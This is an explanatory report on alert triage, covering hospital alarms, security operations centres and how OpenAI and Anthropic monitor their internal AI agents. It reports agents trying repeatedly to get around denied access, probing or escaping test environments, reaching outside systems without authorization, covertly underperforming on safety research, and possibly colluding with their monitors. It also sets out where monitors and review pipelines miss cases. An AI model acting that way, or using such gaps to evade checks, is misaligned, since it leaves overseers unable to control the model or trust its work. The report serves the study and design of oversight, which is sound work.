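Hospitals also use models that predict illness, and one of these shows why buyers should test accuracy figures themselves. Epic, a large supplier of medical records software, developed a widely adopted model that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and found that it was much worse at ranking patients by risk than Epic had reported. At the alert threshold they examined, it missed most of the patients who developed sepsis, and most of its alerts were false.

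A model can do worse in a new hospital than in its developer's tests because the patients are different, because staff record things differently, or because the developer used a more generous definition of success. Agent monitors can do worse for the same three reasons. A vendor may have tested its monitor on short runs or on another company's tasks, or counted an alert as correct even if it came long after the harm.

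The remedy is to test the monitor silently on the company's own recorded runs before anyone relies on it, and to add harmful actions to copies of some runs to measure recall.

### From the bedside to the alert queue

People who review agent runs have some advantages over nurses. They work from a queue, so an alert waits until someone opens it and doesn't interrupt other work. They also avoid the stress caused by noise in intensive care units, which *Reducing medical device alarms by an order of magnitude* puts at an average of 71.9 decibels, comparable to a vacuum cleaner running in the room. Reviewers can ask a colleague for a second opinion or return to a hard case later.

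However, a queue can hide neglect. When a nurse ignores an alarm, other people can hear it, but an alert that a reviewer closes after ten seconds looks the same in the statistics as one that took an hour of careful work. The queue also pressures reviewers to work quickly. Sawyer found in *Cyber Vigilance* that people watching for computer attacks did worse when attacks were rarer and when events came faster. Companies should therefore record how long reviewers spend on each alert and treat a drop in that time as a warning.

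Checking an alert also takes far longer than it does in a hospital, because a reviewer may have to reconstruct hours of an agent's work, while a nurse can often see at a glance that a patient is fine.

The hospital practice of delaying alarms applies only partly to agents. A patient whose heart is failing will usually keep setting off the alarm, so a monitor can wait a minute with little loss. But an agent that has deleted a database may go back to ordinary work at once, so a monitor should send alerts about irreversible acts immediately.

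The largest difference from hospital alarms is that reviewers of agent runs may rarely see a real case. Nurses in Drew and colleagues' study had 1,405 true alarms of the six annotated kinds in a month. Suppose the company with 1,000 runs a day has one harmful run a year. Its two monitors together would still send reviewers about one false alert a day, or 365 a year, and at most one true alert a year. True alerts would make up less than 0.3% of the total, similar to the share of cancers in breast screening, and any particular kind of harm would be rarer still.

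Planting one artificial case a day would raise the share of harmful-looking alerts to about half, and would add only one alert a day to the reviewers' current one. It would also let the company measure how often its reviewers catch harmful cases, which it can't do with a single real case a year. If they caught 70% of 365 planted cases, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. If five reviewers each saw 73 of the cases, the margin for each reviewer would be about 10 points, which is precise enough to identify someone who misses half of them but not to rank the rest.

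With so many planted cases, almost every convincing alert would be artificial, and reviewers might stop treating such alerts as urgent. Evans and colleagues told radiologists that a case was artificial only when they tried to file a final abnormal report. A company could likewise reveal that a case was planted only after the reviewer orders the run to stop, and block that order before it affects real work. The time a reviewer takes to give the order would also show how quickly the company could respond to a real incident.

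## Alert triage in security operations centres

Analysts in a security operations centre watch for attacks. They take alerts from a queue, search logs for an explanation, and close each alert or pass it on, much as reviewers of agent runs would. Like hospital staff, they suffer from alarm fatigue. Researchers have measured what the analysts' queues contain and tested several ways of shortening them.

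### From sensor to senior analyst

Alerts start with sensors, such as antivirus software, server logs and programs that inspect network traffic. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes how security operations centres process the sensors' output. A central system collects it, converts it to a common format and applies correlation rules, which combine related events into one alert. The system then ranks the alerts. First-line analysts, who are often the least experienced, close the harmless ones and escalate the rest to senior colleagues. They usually follow a playbook, a document that lists the steps for each kind of alert.

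Escalating an alert does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. In 2013 criminals stole customers' card details from the retailer Target, which had installed a $1.6 million detection system months earlier. The system detected the malware and Target's centre in Bangalore escalated the alert to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The software could have deleted the malware automatically, but staff had turned that feature off. Alahmadi and colleagues write that most centres avoid automatic responses because a false alarm could disrupt the business.

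### Benign triggers

In *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21 people at seven centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false positives. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate, although *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a triage system, cites it as an empirical finding. Other estimates varied widely. One respondent said that one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

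Interviewees distinguished false alarms, in which the tool misidentifies what happened, from benign triggers, in which it correctly detects harmless activity. For example, a rule that detects outdated Java will keep raising correct alerts at a company that has knowingly kept an old version. One centre investigated a flood of strange network traffic and found that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling anyone. Interviewees attributed most of their "false positives" to benign triggers. The sample was small and came mainly from British security firms, so it can't establish how common benign triggers are elsewhere.

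The distinction matters when a company rewrites its monitor's rules. Suppose one rule raises an alert whenever an agent uses a password it was not given, and it produces 40 alerts in a week:

| Alerts | What happened | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The monitor mistook sample text for a password | The way the monitor recognizes passwords |
| 35 | An agent that publishes software used the publishing key, as its team intended | The list of credentials that this job may use |
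| 1 | An agent repairing a report used an administrator's password it had found | Nothing, because the rule worked |

If the company records 39 false positives, it may conclude that the rule is too sensitive and loosen it, which could suppress the fortieth alert. Better password recognition would remove only four alerts, while adding the publishing key to that job's permissions would remove 35, and the rule would still apply to every other job and every other password. If the company also fine-tunes the monitor on reviewers' verdicts and labels all 39 alerts "harmless", the monitor may learn that it is normal for agents to use passwords they find.

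### What 14 million alerts contained

The best measurement comes from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, whose security team has nine members. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, worked with the team to classify its network alerts from December 2020 to July 2022:

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Benign triggers | 7.1 million | 49% |
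| Attack attempts, which failed | 3.9 million | 27% |
| Unknown | 3.4 million | 24% |
| True attacks, which succeeded | 1,114 | 0.01% |

Even the 0.01% figure overstates how often analysts had a chance to catch an attack. The 1,114 alerts came from three attacks, one of which produced 1,101 alerts. The other two produced 13 in total, or about one in every 1.1 million alerts.

Three causes account for about 94% of the benign triggers: security tests by outside firms, failures in the logging system, and websites that the center hosted for outside organizations. A few well-documented exceptions could therefore remove nearly half of all alerts. But part of the record may be missing after a logging failure, so a company monitoring agents should send those alerts to an engineer instead of suppressing them.

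Identifying the benign triggers took a lot of work because much of the explanation was not in any log, so Yang and colleagues had to build lists of exceptions with two of the centre's analysts. The most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up and not documented.

An automatic system handled 45% of the alerts, mostly by blocking the addresses they came from, which left about 13,800 a day. Most of the failed attacks were scans by strangers on the internet, and a security team can reasonably ignore many of those. A failed attempt by a company's own agent is more informative. If an agent tries to open the payroll database and is blocked, the attempt does no harm, but the agent still has access to everything else it was given.

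The network alerts also missed attacks. They led the team to seven of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. Users or outside parties reported the other four, in which the intruder typically used a valid account and did little that was visible on the network.

Detection also depended on when people were at work. In November 2021 an intruder broke into a database server at 3:42 a.m. The first alert came two minutes later, but no analyst acted until 7:11. Across two decades of incidents, discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 a.m., although the centre is staffed around the clock. A company whose agents work overnight would need either overnight reviewers or a way to pause runs until morning.

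### Writing, tuning and retiring rules

Overly broad and outdated detection rules cause many needless alerts. Interviewees in Alahmadi and colleagues' study said that analysts write rules quickly when a new threat appears, make them broad enough to catch variants, and lack the time to review them. Rules based on an attacker's internet address go out of date when the address changes. Analysts had more confidence in correlation rules they had designed for their own network.

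*Ruling the Unruly* (2025) cites research suggesting that vague rules are a bigger problem than missing ones. It also repeats the criticism that using machine learning to sort alerts after they are raised is an "end of pipe" solution, which leaves their source unchanged. In the publishing example, correcting one job's permissions takes less work than training a model to dismiss 35 alerts a week.

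Incidents are another source of rules. After someone used a compromised account to mine cryptocurrency on the Illinois center's computers, the team wrote a rule to detect this, and it later caught another case. This works for harms that recur, but the rule is written too late to catch the first case.

Tuning usually means suppressing a rule for the people or machines that set it off harmlessly. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* tested this on a set of correlation rules in a simulated company. False alerts fell from 4,310 a day to 62, while recall fell from 69% to 60%. Few teams could review 4,310 alerts a day, so the lower recall is worth accepting. But recall fell by two thirds on kinds of attack that the simulation's designer added after the tuning. A company should therefore retest its exceptions whenever its agents get new tools or permissions, and give each exception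 an expiry date so that someone has to justify renewing it.

### NoDoze: how unusual is the chain of causes?

NoDoze ranks the alerts that another detector has raised. *NODOZE* (Hassan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of two similar alerts, each for a program making an unusual connection to another computer. One program is ransomware that an employee downloaded by mistake, and the other is a diagnostic tool that a technician ran on that employee's computer. The events before and after each connection show which program is the ransomware.

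NoDoze first builds a causal graph of the kind described earlier, tracing backward from the alert to its causes and forward to its effects. It then lists the paths through the alert, up to a maximum length. For each step in a path, it looks up how common that step is across the organization:

share = times this source did this to this target / times this source did this to any target

It multiplies the shares along the path and subtracts the product from 1 to get an anomaly score. If the steps around the diagnostic tool have shares of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the score is about 0.35. If the steps around the ransomware have shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, the score is about 0.99, because one rare step makes the whole path rare. The full method also weights each step by how the programs and files involved usually behave, and corrects for path length, since longer paths would otherwise always look more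 unusual. It then shows the analyst only the most unusual paths. In ten test attacks, this reduced graphs of thousands of items to between 8 and 23 items.

Hassan and colleagues tested NoDoze on 364 alerts from 191 computers at a research company. Fifty came from attacks they simulated, and 314 were false. With the cutoff set low enough to keep all 50 true alerts, NoDoze removed 84% of the false ones, so about half of the remaining alerts were true. They estimate this saves 90 hours of work, assuming 20 minutes per false alert.

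NoDoze lost no true alerts in this test, but only because Hassan and colleagues chose the cutoff using the same alerts. Even if it had kept 50 out of 50 new true alerts, by the rule of three, the true miss rate could still be up to 6%. The method also can't recover an attack that the original detector missed. It can be slow, too. Oliver, Batta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Carbon Filter* that triage based on causal graphs can take over a minute per alert.

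For agents, the chain would run from the user's request through the files and tool results that led to an action. This should help with the reporting-tool example, where the upload is suspicious because of where the data came from. But it would do badly on slow drift, because each time the stock-ordering agent skips the request for approval, skipping it becomes more common in the record and the next omission gets a lower score.

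### DeepCASE: one decision for many alerts

DeepCASE groups similar alerts so that an analyst can decide on a whole group at once. Unlike NoDoze, it doesn't need a record of what each program did. van Ede, Aghakhani and colleagues (2022), in *DEEPCASE*, describe the steps:

1. For each security event, the system takes up to ten earlier events on the same machine, going back no more than a day.
2. A neural network learns to predict the event from the earlier ones, and assigns each earlier event a weight for how much it helped.
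3. The system groups events whose weighted histories are similar. Events that it can't predict confidently, or that have too few close matches, go to an analyst.
4. An analyst examines about ten cases from each group and gives the group a risk level.
5. Later events that match a group get its risk level automatically.

The test used 10.5 million events from 20 organizations over five months. For the first month's two million events, analysts would have had to examine 16,420 cases from 1,642 groups, plus about 111,000 events that fitted no group. Over the following months, the system reduced the number of events they had to examine by 90.5%.

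The system rated 47 of 6.1 million events too low, which van Ede and colleagues report as less than 0.001%. But nearly all of the 6.1 million were harmless or low-risk. Of the roughly 35,000 events with a medium or higher risk, it rated 44 too low, or about one in 800. It hid none of the 12,878 confirmed attack events from analysts, although it rated eight of them one level too low. These figures depend on the original labels, so an attack that nobody had noticed would count as harmless.

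A simpler method, which shows analysts only the first of any identical alerts on a machine each day, saved almost as much work (88%). However, it rated 1.34% of events too low, because a serious event could end up in a batch of minor ones and get the batch's rating.

DeepCASE has the same weakness to a lesser degree. About one group in seven contained events with different risk levels, and these mixed groups were large, averaging about 2,600 events. Checking ten cases revealed a mixed group about 85% of the time. Raising that rate to 95% took 95 cases, and 99% took 262. If a group of 2,600 contains a single attack, ten random cases will include it 0.4% of the time. An analyst's decision on a group of agent alerts should therefore not cover irreversible acts, such as deleting a database, even if hundreds of similar alerts were harmless.

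### Language models as first-line analysts

A language model can search logs and read what it finds, so it could in principle do a first-line analyst's whole job. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying four days of recorded activity that included a staged attack. They gave a model 1,247 alerts, one at a time, and it had to decide what to search for before closing or escalating each one. They tried five common ways of organizing the work, such as having the model review its own decision or taking a majority vote of several investigations.

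The five approaches wrongly closed between 40% and 70% of the 225 attack alerts. The model often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong. When its searches for related activity found nothing, four of the five approaches closed at least 88% of attack alerts. Self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but overturned 79 right ones. Four approaches gathered less evidence before closing an alert than before escalating one, although closing it ends the investigation.

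Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system to correct these faults. One agent plans the investigation and proposes a decision, and another runs the searches. A third, which doesn't share the first one's reasoning, challenges the proposal. A fourth judges the dispute, requires stronger evidence for closing an alert than for escalating it, and can order more searches. The system wrongly closed only 3.1% of attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts.

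The improvement is large, but the test was easier than it looks because two rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts, fewer than the new system missed. Only two alerts involved the intruder gaining higher privileges, so the test provides little evidence of how well the system catches rare, serious steps. The new system also escalated about 1% of harmless alerts. At that rate, the Illinois center's remaining 13,800 alerts a day would lead to about 160 needless escalations.

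*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* also found that language models closed too many true alerts. In its simulation, a model closed 90% of the false positives it received, but also 31% to 44% of the attacks. In all six attempts, training a small model with rewards for correct verdicts made it close more alerts from unfamiliar kinds of attack.

A fixed limit on the model's authority worked better. In the complete system, alerts above a certain risk score went straight to analysts, and the model could close others only when its confidence was high. About 80% of the detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's output. The model closed none of the 25 attacks left to it in the first three simulated companies, but it closed four attacks in three new companies. The limit cannot help with attacks that earlier stages miss, and the whole system detected only 17% of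 attacks of unfamiliar kinds.

Models do much better when someone else has gathered the evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, since succeeded by newer models, correctly classified all 50 true alerts and 46 of 50 false ones in one set. In a smaller set, it correctly classified 4 of 5 true alerts and 27 of 30 false ones. Tsegai and colleagues note that the test supplied a recording of the relevant network traffic with each alert, so the model didn't have to find it. Before a model reads an alert about an agent, a company could likewise attach the user's request, the agent's permissions and the source of any data the agent sent.

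Human analysts are an imperfect standard too. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested 12 employees of a working centre on real alerts from that centre. The employees judged 83% of the alerts correctly but could rarely give a correct justification. Their written reasons would therefore be poor training data for a model, and a later reviewer couldn't rely on them to check a closed alert. Requiring analysts and models to cite the specific log entries behind each decision would make that check easier.

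### Checking the alerts that nobody sees

A wrong suppression rule, group decision or automatic closure hides every later case of the same kind, and the shorter queue looks like an improvement. In the publishing example, a broad exception for that job would also hide the alert if its agent used the key to publish something harmful.

Combining alerts can also destroy evidence. The Illinois center's software merged repeated scans into one alert and left out the list of machines scanned, so only 52% of alerts identified their target. Yang and colleagues recovered many of the missing targets from connection logs, which the center deletes after two years. A closed alert may matter later. The intruder who broke into the database server had scanned the center's network on five days about a month earlier, raising one alert each time. A system that monitors AI agents should therefore keep closed alerts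 on record and still count them toward any running suspicion score for the same agent.

Randomly sampling closed alerts, the usual remedy suggested for these dangers, works poorly when true cases are rare, as it does for whole runs. In the earlier example, reviewers could read ten alerts a day, and a second monitor closed about 190. If one harmful run a day reaches that monitor and it wrongly closes 10% of the alerts for such runs, it makes one of these mistakes every ten days on average. Reviewers who read two randomly chosen closed alerts a day, a fifth of their capacity, would find a wrongly closed one about every two and a half years.

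Sampling works better when it targets a particular exception or group. Suppose reviewers read the first 20 alerts that a new exception closes. If one in five of the alerts it closes is harmful, they have a 99% chance of finding at least one harmful alert. If one in 100 is harmful, the chance is 18%. The earlier advice on weighted samples also applies, so reviewers should read more of the alerts that a model closed after its searches found nothing.

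A team can test the closing stage with planted harmful runs without using reviewers' time, because software can check whether each one was closed. If the system closes 10 of 100 planted runs, it probably misses between 4% and 16% of similar runs. Repeating the test after each new exception would show whether the exception hides more than its author intended, at least for the kinds of harm in the planted set.

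When people check closed alerts, those alerts should appear in the ordinary queue without a label marking them as closed. A reviewer who knows the system has already judged an alert harmless has a reason to agree quickly.

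## Monitoring in use at AI companies

AI companies use their own agents heavily, and few of the alerts these agents set off reach a person. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates that people review less than 0.01% of what agents do inside the leading companies. In August 2026, Anthropic alone had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. Most of what outsiders know about how companies monitor these agents comes from the companies themselves, which choose what to publish and how to measure it.

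### OpenAI's monitor of coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor that reviews its internal coding agents' sessions after they end. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the monitor runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's models. It reads the whole session, including the user's messages, the agent's reasoning trace, its tool calls and their results, and looks for behavior that conflicts with what the user wanted or with the company's security rules. It assigns any problem a category and a severity within 30 minutes of the session's end, and sends suspicious cases to people. The monitor covered more than 99.9% of the coding agents' traffic.

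OpenAI's monitor checked tens of millions of runs in five months. It gave no real run the highest severity rating, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as a model that schemes coherently against the company. It rated about 1,000 runs as moderate severity, and many of those came from deliberate tests by OpenAI's staff.

A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, few enough for people to investigate properly. If "tens of millions" means 30 million, the monitor raised one such alert for every 30,000 runs. Its false positive rate at that severity must therefore be extremely low, but a threshold that strict may also miss a lot. OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real work. The lack of alerts at the highest severity therefore shows only that such alerts are rare, since a monitor that couldn't recognize scheming would also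 have raised none.

Two results give some evidence about the monitor's recall. It flagged every case that employees had reported separately, and it found others that they had not reported. It also scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, although OpenAI noted that the test was easier than real work in several respects.

The alerts also helped OpenAI fix a cause of bad behavior. One agent that was denied access to something tried several ways around the restriction before switching to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this. Rewriting the instructions made similar cases rarer but did not eliminate them.

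OpenAI later set a target for how quickly staff respond, too. Alerts now notify staff directly, according to Pistillo and colleagues, who cite OpenAI's technical report on its agents' attack on the company Hugging Face. Staff should either quickly establish that an alert is false or pause the agent within 30 minutes.

### Anthropic's staged review

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed several layers of monitoring, including after-the-fact review of its coding agent Claude Code, checks on proposed code changes, security monitoring, and whatever staff happened to notice in ordinary use. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the company's next report, two Claude models do the first reading in the after-the-fact review. One receives only what an agent writes, and the other also receives the input the agent was responding to.

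| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Other outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls by common coding agents | Input and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

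About half of the text from common agent software reaches the second monitor at some point. That is more than a reader might expect from the 25% in the table, probably because each input repeats much of the run so far. This repetition also helps the monitor detect chains of ordinary-looking steps. In the reporting-tool example, a monitor given only the upload command could not identify the test folder's contents as customer data, but one also given the input might. However, a sampled call can reveal only what happened before it.

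The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, or about 100,000 a week. Further stages filter and summarize these until about 50 remain for researchers to read. Pistillo and colleagues infer that Anthropic's most-used internal platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people read at most one in a million. Anthropic says these reviews almost always happen within a week of the activity, and within a few days when a model is newly deployed.

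Reviewing fifty transcripts a week is manageable, but it means the middle stages close 1,999 of every 2,000 flags. If more than 50 of the week's flags were serious, people could not see them all, however good the summaries were. The August report also acknowledges that the monitoring doesn't cover all agents and that there are simple ways to disable it, though the public version leaves out the specifics.

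Later that month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that the after-the-fact monitoring now covered most other internal uses of agents based on its most advanced models. It also admitted to a gap in the monitoring of evaluations, the tests of what a model can do: Anthropic had watched some high-risk evaluations live, but had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. On July 23, Anthropic began the review that uncovered its models' unauthorized access to outside systems, although the earliest cases dated from April.

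Other companies have published much less. Pistillo and colleagues cite a June 2026 Google DeepMind roadmap on controlling AI agents, but the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) knew of only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had published information about their after-the-fact monitoring. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a generalized AI lab with the same three stages: an automated monitor, a stage that filters and summarizes, and a small team of people. It lists collusion between the monitor and the agent as a recognized risk, because both are advanced models built in similar ways.

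### Correct flags that people dismissed

Anthropic also monitors its training environments, the simulated tasks its models practice on. A flawed environment may reward a model for cheating, and Anthropic has found that such flaws contribute disproportionately to bad behavior elsewhere. Automated monitors flagged suspect environments, and a person decided each case. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April it stopped changing its environments for about a month. During that time it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

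Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic did not say how often this happened. Overload or unclear standards seem likelier as the main explanation than the low-prevalence effect, because flaws were not rare and affected more than one environment in ten. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. The case gives companies that monitor agents a reason to recheck some of the alerts that people closed, as well as those that software closed.

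### Checking actions before they run

Claude Code used to ask its users to approve commands one at a time, and they approved 97% of the requests. Its "auto mode" replaces most of these requests with an automated check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files and edit files in its own project without this check. Most riskier actions, such as running commands and sending web requests, go to a two-stage classifier. The first stage gives a one-word verdict and leans toward blocking. The second reasons about the actions the first flagged.

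The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to allow an action, and it keeps instructions hidden in a document from reaching the classifier. When Anthropic included the explanations and tool results, the classifier did worse at catching actions that went beyond what users had authorized.

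| | Harmless actions blocked | Real unauthorized actions missed | Simulated data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, for example because the user had approved something similar. Prakash's stock-ordering agent made the same mistake about its manager's approvals, so this kind of check might well let its orders through.

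When the classifier blocks an action, the agent learns why and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks the user. If no user is available, it ends the run. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a harmless run would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 checked actions on average. A fixed total may therefore suit a run of a few hours, but a limit on blocks per thousand actions would make more sense for a run that lasts for days.

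Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode with human approval. Each of 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, and partway through, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer would. Even so, the result is strong evidence against relying on people to approve every action in a long run.

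Anthropic also reports that serious unrequested harm was less common with auto mode in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained such harm, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. This evidence is weaker because users who choose auto mode may do different kinds of work.

Auto mode is the default for Claude Code inside Anthropic. In one long session there, auto mode flagged commands that would have shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of programs and deleted training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Reviewing the session afterward would have caught these commands only after they had run.

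### Pausing or ending a run

After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic built a stricter live classifier for its evaluations. It detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it, or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, alerts a person, and ends the task so that the agent can't look for another way to do the same thing. Anthropic uses a similar classifier in its higher-risk training environments, modified so that training doesn't encourage models to evade it.

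OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. The model kept looking for ways around restrictions where earlier models would have given up, and some of its steps looked acceptable individually but led to an outcome that nobody would have approved. OpenAI suspended internal access to the model and added a live monitor that reads the whole run so far. The monitor can pause the run and alert the user, who can let it continue if the alarm is false.

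OpenAI tested its new safeguards by recreating situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The test was small and covered only kinds of harm OpenAI already knew about. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt less. OpenAI says this has not weakened the safeguards, but it does not report recall before and after the change.

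### Planted cases and the whole pipeline

Companies, like researchers, test their monitors with planted transcripts. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* mainly criticizes the published results for covering only part of the process. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag planted transcripts, but not how many pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI says its monitor flagged everything employees had reported, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases.

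An invented example shows how much this can hide. Suppose a company plants 1,000 harmful runs at random among its agents' work:

| Stage | Share that passes | Planted runs left | What the two companies publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor reads the run | 50% | 500 | Some coverage figures |
| The monitor flags it | 90% | 450 | Anthropic's rate on planted runs |
| Later filters keep it | 60% | 270 | No rate |
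| A reviewer escalates it | 70% | 189 | No rate |

This company could accurately report that its monitor has 90% recall, although people act on only 19% of the harmful runs. Improving the monitor's recall to 95% would raise that share to 20%, while doubling coverage would raise it to 38%. A company that measures only the monitor can't tell which improvement would help most.

GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of activity they monitor in each kind of deployment, the share of planted transcripts that reach a person, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. It also asks companies to make planted attacks realistic, since the figures mean little otherwise.

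Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge parts of the problem. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps", and note that OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. According to a correction to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), attempts to defeat the company's monitoring had tested one key component, not the full system.

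Apollo Research, the AI safety company where Pistillo and colleagues work, tests other companies' monitors. It planted attacks in real coding runs to test the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo has run a similar test on OpenAI's automatic check of agents' actions.

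To test the whole pipeline, Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws across all agent activity, including the parts that no monitor covers, and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. They cite airport screening and medical laboratories in the United States, which must analyze test samples, without being told the correct results, alongside those of real patients. They warn that such tests probably overstate how well real flaws are detected, because both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

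Planted cases can also reveal that a monitor has stopped working. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's classifiers for dangerous biology requests were off from May 2025 to April 2026 for outside contractors who give feedback on its models. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the log of what they flagged. The gap covered about 133 million exchanges, and a later review found no evidence of concerning misuse. Planting one request each day, with an alarm if no flag appeared, would probably have exposed the problem within a day.

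Outside assessors could check a company's results by examining which flags reach reviewers and how quickly people act on them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as a promising subject for assessors working inside a company, but warns that monitoring systems change so often that findings soon become outdated. The work can also be expensive. When METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries from one incident, they spent six days on site instead of the planned two, and the AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000.

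### Harm that no single run shows

A planted transcript works as a test only if a careful reader could find the harm in it. But an agent could do harm by secretly working less well than it can, which may not be visible in any one transcript. In an invented example, a model completes 10% of the graded items in a set of coding tasks when its instructions describe the work as safety research, and 16% when they describe the same work as research to make AI more capable. Pistillo and colleagues cite an OpenAI report on this behavior, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), when they discuss how agents might sabotage AI research.

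A single poor result is weak evidence that the model is holding back, because it usually fails under either description. If a task has ten graded items and the model's success on each is independent of the others, it will complete none of them 35% of the time at the lower rate and 17% of the time at the higher one. A complete failure would therefore only double the odds that the model was holding back, and a monitor that flagged every such failure would mostly flag runs in which it was not.

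If tasks are independent, a comparison would need about 490 under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. It would need more if tasks in the same run tend to succeed or fail together. The tasks must also be matched for difficulty, since real safety research may be harder than other work. Running the same tasks on an earlier model would be a useful check, because a difference that appears only in the new model is unlikely to come from the tasks.

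As part of its routine monitoring, a company could test each new model by giving agents the same task with different stated purposes and comparing the results. This would reveal a pattern of underperformance, but it would not show which past results were unreliable, so the company might have to repeat important work with another model.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic caught several attacks through customers' compromised accounts only by looking across many requests over time. This is one reason the company is moving toward keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days.

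### Choosing between live and after-the-fact monitoring

The arrangements at the two companies differ in how soon they act and in what a false alarm costs:

| Arrangement | When it acts | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | Before an action runs | A retry, or the user's attention after repeated blocks |
| Anthropic's evaluation classifier | Before an action runs | The rest of the task |
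| OpenAI's live monitor | During the run | A wait until the user looks |
| OpenAI's after-the-fact monitor | Within 30 minutes of the session's end | A reviewer's time |
| Anthropic's after-the-fact review | Usually within a week | Computing, and occasionally a reviewer's time |

Far more false alarms are acceptable when monitoring happens after the fact, because a flag doesn't stop anyone's work. If each of Anthropic's 100,000 weekly flags had paused a run, and a person had needed five minutes to review and restart it, the company would have needed about 200 full-time reviewers. Claude sessions already spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, according to an Anthropic estimate quoted by Pistillo and colleagues.

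Live monitoring can also take more computation. An after-the-fact monitor can read a run once, or read only a sample, while a live monitor has to check every action that could do harm as the run proceeds. Auto mode reduces the computation by letting low-risk actions through unchecked and by reasoning only about the actions that the first stage flags. The second stage also reuses nearly all of the first stage's processing of the input. Anthropic describes the number of extra tokens used as small, and it stopped charging most Claude Code subscribers for them in August 2026.

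The delay in after-the-fact monitoring grows with the length of the run. If a monitor starts only when a session ends, a harmful turn in the first hour of a ten-hour session goes unread for at least nine hours, even if the review takes only minutes. Reviewing each hour's activity during the run would shorten the delay without making the agent wait, although some chains of related steps would be split across reviews.

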